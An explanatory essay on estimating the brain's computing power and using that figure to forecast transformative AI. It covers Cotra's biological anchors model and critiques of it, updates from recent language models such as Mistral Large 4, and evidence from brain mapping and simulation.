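*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known use of these figures. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. The anchors are quantities from biology that suggest how much computation it might take to train such an AI. Epoch AI describes the approach as treating the brain as a "proof of concept".

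Cotra's central estimate for the brain is about 1e15 FLOP/s. She assumes that a transformative model would need roughly ten times as much, to allow for how sophisticated the designs of 2020 seemed, so her distribution for the model centres on 1e16. To get from running the model to training it, she uses this formula:

> training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the FLOP/s the model uses when it works at human speed, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^0.8 is the number of training examples it needs, where K is a constant. H, the effective horizon, is roughly how many seconds of experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run a long project might wait months. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, and her median estimate of training compute ranges from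 about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP depending on the horizon.

She then gave each of six hypotheses a probability of roughly predicting the minimum needed with 2020 methods:

| Hypothesis | Basis for the training estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times the computation a brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | The 1e16 model, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
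| Genome | The 1e16 model, with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The 1e16 model, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The 1e16 model, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | 10% |

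Brain compute feeds directly into the first five, which have 80% of the weight. The combination is a linear pool with a residual component, and Cotra reports the residual more openly than most forecasters would. She says a residual weight of 25% would also be defensible, but she can't see how anyone would defend 50%. She drew an arbitrary curve for the residual, told readers its position was meaningless, and assumed that transformative AI won't arrive this century in the residual case.

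Before combining the curves, she lowered the probability that a training budget companies could already afford would be enough, since a company would probably have built such a system if it were. This removed about 30% of the lifetime curve and 10% of the short-horizon curve. As she points out, her charts misrepresent this loss. Her plotting software rescaled each curve to the same total area, so a hypothesis that had lost credibility looked taller instead of smaller. She accounted for the loss in the weights.

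According to the essay *Biological Anchors*, the resulting forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100.

### Where the width changes

In the three hypotheses that use horizons, each order of magnitude of error in brain compute becomes 1.8 orders of magnitude in training compute. Cotra assumes that parameters rise in proportion to FLOP/s, so a model ten times larger needs 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63, times as much computation to train. The worked example's 90% interval would therefore widen from 5.7 orders of magnitude to 10.3.

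Cotra estimates that a model might perform between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOPs per parameter each second, but for simplicity she uses a single ratio of about 30, which also narrows the distribution. If that range of four orders of magnitude is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, including it would widen the 10.3 orders of magnitude only to about 10.7.

Using a single value caused a much larger error in another part of the forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, compares the forecast with later data on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in his 2023 update of her model, expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error was in algorithms, which became about 3 times as efficient each year instead of the predicted 1.3 times. Cotra had relied mainly on one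 paper about image classifiers and said that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

The retrospective also cites a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for algorithmic efficiency and the rate at which computing gets cheaper. Fixing these values can make the distribution of dates far too narrow, even if the forecaster describes brain compute carefully.

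Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, centre their forecast on a different estimate of the brain's computing power, 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. That range gets only about 5% in Carlsmith's table, if the 20% he gives to a wider range is spread evenly over its four orders of magnitude. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give an 80% chance that it will need computing power within four orders of magnitude of the brain's.

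"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" estimates that current hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than a brain and will improve by no more than about two. AGI would then be affordable only if it needed a thousandth of the brain's computation or less. A normal curve with 80% of its probability within four orders of magnitude of the centre gives this a 17% chance, close to the 16% the paper reports for running costs below $25 an hour. Using only the central figure would have given a chance of zero.

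If the brain figure were 1e15 instead of about 3e20, and their hardware gap shrank to match, the same curve would give 79%. Their overall probability, the product of ten factors, would rise from 0.4% to about 2%. Their pessimism doesn't depend on brain compute alone, but the centre of the brain-compute distribution affects this factor more than anything else in the calculation.

### Width in years

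The simplest way to turn width into time is to ask how long computing power takes to grow by that much:

> years = orders of magnitude ÷ log10(yearly growth factor)

If the compute available for an AI system grows fivefold a year, its base-10 logarithm rises by about 0.70 a year. Compute then takes about 1.4 years to grow by one order of magnitude and about 7 years to grow by five. The fivefold rate is illustrative, and the table includes others.

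| Growth per year | One order of magnitude | Five orders of magnitude | The example's 90% interval (5.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 17 years | 19 years |
| 3.6-fold | 1.8 years | 9 years | 10 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 7 years | 8 years |
| 10.7-fold | 1.0 years | 5 years | 6 years |

Fast growth makes even large disagreements about the brain seem manageable. Counting the whole interval as waiting time overstates the wait, because computers have already passed much of it. The Fugaku supercomputer reached 4e17 FLOP/s by 2020, and the worked example gives about an 87% chance that this is enough. The top of the 90% interval, about 1e19 FLOP/s, is 25 times higher, or two years away at fivefold annual growth. On these inputs, raw computing speed is unlikely to be what limits AI.

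The calculation also leaves out training compute. With Cotra's factor of 1.8, a difference of five orders of magnitude in brain compute becomes nine in training compute, and a difference of 7 years becomes 13.

Finally, the calculation assumes that growth is steady and that the forecaster knows the rate. Companies can't multiply their spending fivefold every year indefinitely, and when growth slows, the upper end of the interval moves further into the future than the lower end. An error in the rate can also move the date a lot. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years to close at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. At the slower rate, the brain compute estimate would have to be off by about a thousandfold to move the date by the same ten years.

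### Whether brain compute constrains the date

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a more basic problem than a wrong growth rate. He thinks the date of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Only the trend in available hardware is easy to graph. The brain shows roughly how much computation evolution's design uses, but engineers will use a different design, and nobody knows how much computation that will require.

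His main analogy is with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that cells and chips use energy very differently. He argues that if we understood how brains and future AI systems use computation, we would find comparing their computing power just as useless.

Yudkowsky also denies that a wide distribution solves the problem. "Doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you," he writes. He doesn't accept that the errors are equally likely in both directions either. As knowledge accumulates, the most efficient known way to build an AI takes less computation, so an estimate based on today's methods will tend to be too high. His example is an earlier forecast based on all the computation in evolutionary history, about 1e43 operations, which he says he dismissed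 at the time as absurdly large.

The energy analogy is a good argument against inferring that AI will arrive when computers match the brain, but a weaker one against the claim that a given number of FLOP/s is enough. The fact that a brain can run on 20 watts doesn't show that a chip could, whereas an estimate of sufficient FLOP/s is about what a computer could do with the right software. Carlsmith claims no more than this. He thinks sufficient FLOP/s are probably available already and that this leaves the question of when people will build such a system "wide open".

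In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method but still finds it very useful for setting a bound on when AI will arrive. If a certain training run would work, then AI should arrive by about the time someone can afford the run and is willing to pay for it, and a cheaper method would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky's expectation that researchers will find cheaper methods is compatible with such a bound. But the bound depends on assumptions about training that no study of the brain can confirm.

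Cotra's forecast allows for progress in algorithms. She stresses that her distribution applies to the methods of 2020 and that later methods should need less computing power. Yudkowsky doubts that a steady rate of improvement can represent new ideas. He argues that if the computing power needed for a task halves every two or three years, the techniques of 2006 should have been enough to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times as much as DeepMind's AlphaGo used. His essay is an imaginary dialogue in which he leaves Open Philanthropy's reply to this challenge blank.

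So far, events partly support both sides. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that progress has stayed fairly smooth and measurable, without the kind of shift that would make Cotra's framework useless. John Crox put newer growth figures into Davidson's version of the model and got a forecast of AGI in 2030. The retrospective also credits Yudkowsky with rightly expecting AI well before 2050.

None of this tests the anchors, because compute can grow on trend whether or not the brain is a good guide to how much compute AI needs. The retrospective reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast. This is partly because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and the retrospective's author can't tell whether that was good design or luck.

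### What a good report shows

A reader should be able to see what the forecaster estimated, rebuild the distribution and find out which choices matter. For the worked example, whose inputs are illustrative, a compact report could look like this:

| Item | Entry for the worked example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Fewest 16-bit FLOP/s that would be enough, with the right software, for every cognitive task a typical adult can do, at least as well and as fast; excludes training |
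| Quantiles | 5%: 2e13; 25%: 4e14; 50%: 3e15; 75%: 4e16; 95%: 1e19 |
| Weights | Mechanism 0.6, vision 0.2, bandwidth 0.2, in a linear pool |
| Dependence | Mechanism and bandwidth share a count of spikes; treating all three lines as sound and independent would narrow the 90% interval to 2e14–8e16 |
| Residual share | 10%, spread evenly over the exponents from 13 to 25, with 90% trust in an energy ceiling of 7e21 |
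| Median with one line removed | 3e16 without mechanism, 2e15 without vision, 1e15 without bandwidth (before adding the residual and ceiling) |

Under this definition, the figure does not estimate the compute needed for training or for emulating a brain's chemistry. Five quantiles are harder to misread than two statements about how much compute would be sufficient, and they show that the upper tail is longer than the lower one. Anyone who rejects the mechanism estimate should have a median about ten times higher, as the last row shows.

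The forecaster should also publish the random draws behind the distribution, or the code that produces them. Someone estimating training costs can then put each draw through the formula, together with a draw each for the growth rate and the horizon, instead of starting from 3e15 and guessing the width again at the end.

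## Revising the distribution when new evidence arrives

New AI systems appear every month, and neuroscientists keep publishing larger maps and recordings of brains. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which such news should change a forecaster's distribution:

> new credence in a range ∝ old credence × chance of the evidence if the true figure is in that range

New evidence should change the distribution only if it is more likely under some values of brain compute than under others. If a forecaster would have thought an impressive new system equally likely whether brain compute was 1e14 or 1e18 FLOP/s, its release shouldn't change the distribution.

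A failure may be the software's fault, so it should move the distribution much less than a success. Suppose developers test a system that runs on 1e13 FLOP/s. If it did everything a typical adult can do, the credence in every higher minimum would fall to zero. Suppose instead that it fails at something. The worked example gives a 3% credence that less than 1e13 is enough. Failure is certain if the true minimum is higher, and has a chance of, say, 90% if it is lower. The new credence is:

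> 0.03 × 0.9 ÷ (0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 1) = 2.7%

Failure would be stronger evidence if many teams had worked with that budget for years. If the chance that they would all fail despite having enough compute were only 50%, the credence would fall to 1.5%.

### What a language model costs to run

The French company Mistral released a preview of its language model Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model produces each token (a word or part of a word) using only four of its 128 "expert" subnetworks, plus one that is always on. About 52 billion of its trillion parameters are therefore active at a time. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives a range of 49 to 52 billion.

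For each token, an active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOPs. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, on its page *Mistral*, gives a measured speed of 93 tokens per second for the preview:

> 2 × 49 billion × 93 = about 9e12 FLOP/s

This is almost exactly the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanism range. The speed is partly a commercial choice, because a provider can usually serve each user faster by putting fewer users on a machine. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, says it can run the older Mistral Large 3 at more than five million tokens per second per megawatt, with each user getting 40 tokens per second. That is about 8 watts per user, less than half the brain's power use.

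The rule of two FLOPs per parameter leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. In a hypothetical model with 60 layers, each 8,000 numbers wide, standard attention over 100,000 earlier tokens takes 4 × 60 × 8,000 × 100,000, or about 2e11 FLOPs per token. That is twice what the parameters take in Large 4, although many developers use forms of attention that need less compute. The calculation above also leaves out input tokens, each of which takes about as much compute as an output token.

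Leaving out memory is a larger omission. All of the model's trillion parameters have to be held in memory even though few are active at a time, and Mistral's published examples run the model on eight graphics chips. Eight B200s could perform about 1.8e16 FLOP/s, nearly 2,000 times the arithmetic that one user's text requires, though many users share that capacity.

### What the models can and can't do

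Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* collects results in which the Large 4 preview scored 54.7% on a test of financial analysis, slightly above the 53.5% of OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6 Astra. The preview also led on legal work, with 15.8% to Astra's 5.4%, but Astra was far ahead on command-line work, with 59.6% to 22.7%. Large 4's scores also vary widely within cybersecurity, where Tom's Hardware reports 82% on one test and 16% on another.

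These comparisons show that a model can be useful across many kinds of desk work at 9e12 FLOP/s. They don't include human scores, so they can't establish that this is enough for human-level work in any of these fields. They also show that less compute can be enough for this level of performance, since GLM-5.3-Flash, with 18 billion active parameters, scored 42 on Artificial Analysis' general index, compared with 38 for the Large 4 preview.

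The relevance of this to the whole brain is debatable. If the brain's tasks needed 1e18 FLOP/s, then programming, financial analysis and conversation in many languages could all be done, though imperfectly, with about a hundred-thousandth of that. This seems a surprisingly small share for so much of what people find intellectually difficult.

How hard people find a task may be a bad guide to how much computation it needs. Moravec argued in the 1980s that evolution had refined perception and movement for far longer than abstract reasoning, so the tasks people find easy may need the most computing power. Calculators fit this pattern because they need little computing power to do arithmetic that people find hard, and language models may fit it too. A language model has also been trained on far more text than anyone could read. The brain may use much of its computation to learn from little experience,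 which the model doesn't have to do.

The summary sheet *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different from brains. This is a good objection to using language models to estimate how much computing power a brain-like model would need, but it is weaker here because the forecaster's question allows any program.

The choice of task can greatly change the estimate, as vision shows. Large 4 accepts images, but answering a question about one picture is much less demanding than watching a scene. If the model turned each picture into 1,000 tokens, an illustrative figure, then at ten pictures a second it would have to process 10,000 tokens a second. That would take 1e15 FLOP/s, a hundred times the 1e13 needed to write text. A program designed for video could avoid much of this computation by reusing its work on earlier frames. Still,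 1e13 isn't a safe figure for everything the model can do, and it's even less safe for everything a brain can do.

Learning during use would also require more computation. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) describes growth and development as a stark contrast between present AI systems and living things. A deployed language model can use notes and earlier text, but its weights normally stay fixed. If it adjusted them by gradient descent after every token, the arithmetic would roughly triple, to 3e13 FLOP/s. It still might not learn a new job as well as a person does, since that depends on software as much as compute. Tests of text and images also provide almost no evidence about movement. A robot that could cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, using a known amount of computing power, would provide much more.

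### Long reasoning and parallel agents

A model can often do better by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its FLOP/s may stay the same while the total work rises, so the comparison with a person has to include the time each takes:

> FLOP/s needed = total FLOPs used on the task ÷ seconds a person takes

Artificial Analysis later tested the released version of Large 4 on a revised index. The model scored 26 at high effort, averaging 15.0 minutes per task, and 23 at medium effort, averaging 11.3 minutes. At 1e13 FLOP/s, 15 minutes of work takes 9e15 FLOPs. The model could match the pace of a person who needs an hour for the same task on 2.5e12 FLOP/s, but it would need 3e13 FLOP/s to match someone who needs five minutes. Even 3e13 FLOP/s might not be enough in practice, because the model writes its tokens one after another and extra chips can't always speed this up.

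Parallel agents also raise the total. If a hundred copies work together on a problem, the computing budget is a hundred times larger, and it should include failed attempts if the system needed them to find a good answer. Copies that serve different people don't count towards one another's budgets. In Shiller's example, one model on one group of chips might provide conversations for a hundred virtual friends. Counting all the chips' computation towards each conversation would overstate its budget a hundredfold.

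### A worked update

The table applies Bayes' rule to the example's distribution. The evidence is that models running on roughly 1e13 FLOP/s do many kinds of desk work usefully but unreliably. The chances in the third column are illustrative judgements, and they fall as brain compute rises because broad success with so little compute would be more surprising if the brain's tasks needed far more.

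| FLOP/s needed | Old credence | Chance of the evidence | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1e13 | 3% | 60% | 5% |
| 1e13 to 1e15 | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| 1e15 to 1e17 | 43% | 30% | 37% |
| 1e17 to 1e21 | 18% | 15% | 8% |
| Above 1e21 | 1% | 10% | 0.3% |

The credence that 1e15 is enough rises from 38% to 55%. Someone persuaded by Moravec's argument would give the new evidence more similar chances across the ranges. With chances of 50% in the two lowest ranges, 45% in the middle one and 40% in the top two, the credence rises only to 41%. The size of the update therefore depends mostly on how much desk work has in common with the rest of what brains do, which benchmark scores don't measure.

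A forecaster should make this update only once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has 49 billion active parameters, and *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed* gives its speed as 78.1 tokens per second, which works out to about 8e12 FLOP/s. But its success was easy to predict from similar models, however much computing power the brain needs, so it adds very little evidence. Anyone who already had language models in mind when drawing the original curves should make a smaller update.

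### What brain maps and simulations add

Neuroscience mainly informs the inputs to the mechanism estimate. The synapse count is the easiest input to improve because tracing wiring is now far cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per reconstructed neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing some 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. At that density, a human cortex of about 500,000 cubic millimetres would have 2.5e14 synapses, well within the range already in use, although density differs between species. More unusually, the project's researchers had also recorded about 75,000 neurons in the same tissue while the mouse watched videos, and they found that neurons with similar responses are more likely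 to connect. Researchers could eventually use this kind of data to learn how far a program can replace groups of neurons with something simpler, but it doesn't yet give a number of FLOPs per spike.

Fly simulations bear more directly on that number. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fruit fly's brain from its wiring map, using very simple spiking neurons. When they activated the model's taste neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and help start feeding. This is some evidence that neuron models that need little computation can be adequate. The evidence covers only a few behaviours, though, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that brain models still largely omit neuromodulation.

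The useful evidence from the fly model is whether it behaves like a fly. Multiplying its compute by the ratio of human to fly neurons would only repeat the mechanism estimate, with the same assumption about compute per neuron. Likewise, simulations on large groups of graphics chips now approach the human brain in size, but they show what hardware can run, not how much compute a brain's tasks need.

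Better recordings could improve the estimate of firing rates. Voltage imaging, which can detect single spikes, has gone from recording hundreds of neurons to tens of thousands since 2008. A method that records every cell in view would also reduce the bias towards active cells found in electrode recordings.

### Which results would narrow the distribution most

A forecaster can't expect future evidence to move the estimate in a particular direction. If they did, they should move it already. Suppose the credence that 1e15 is enough is now 55%, and there is a 60% chance that simple neurons will prove adequate for a full fly emulation. If that success would raise the credence to 65%, failure has to lower it to 40%, because 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 40% = 55%. The forecaster can still predict which studies are likely to cause large changes:

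| Possible result | What it informs | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| One system does a typical adult's tasks, including physical ones, on a known budget | The minimum itself | Removes all probability above that budget |
| An emulated fly or fish behaves and learns normally with simple neurons | FLOPs per spike, learning | Lowers and narrows the mechanism estimate |
| The emulation works only with detailed dendrites or chemistry | FLOPs per spike, learning | Raises the estimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude |
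| Unbiased recordings give an average firing rate | Spikes per second | Up to half an order of magnitude either way |
| A complete map gives the human synapse count | Number of synapses | Up to half an order of magnitude either way |

Some cheaper results would be more informative than the most expensive ones. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete mouse wiring map would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. Zanichelli and colleagues think faithful emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons may be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. Such an emulation would test the weakest part of the mechanism estimate, the choice of biological detail, although human neurons might need more detail than a fly's.

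A working human emulation is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Until then, AI systems are likely to provide the strongest evidence about sufficient compute budgets. Evaluators could make that evidence much more useful with little extra work by reporting the total FLOPs a system used on each task, along with how well people did and how long they took.
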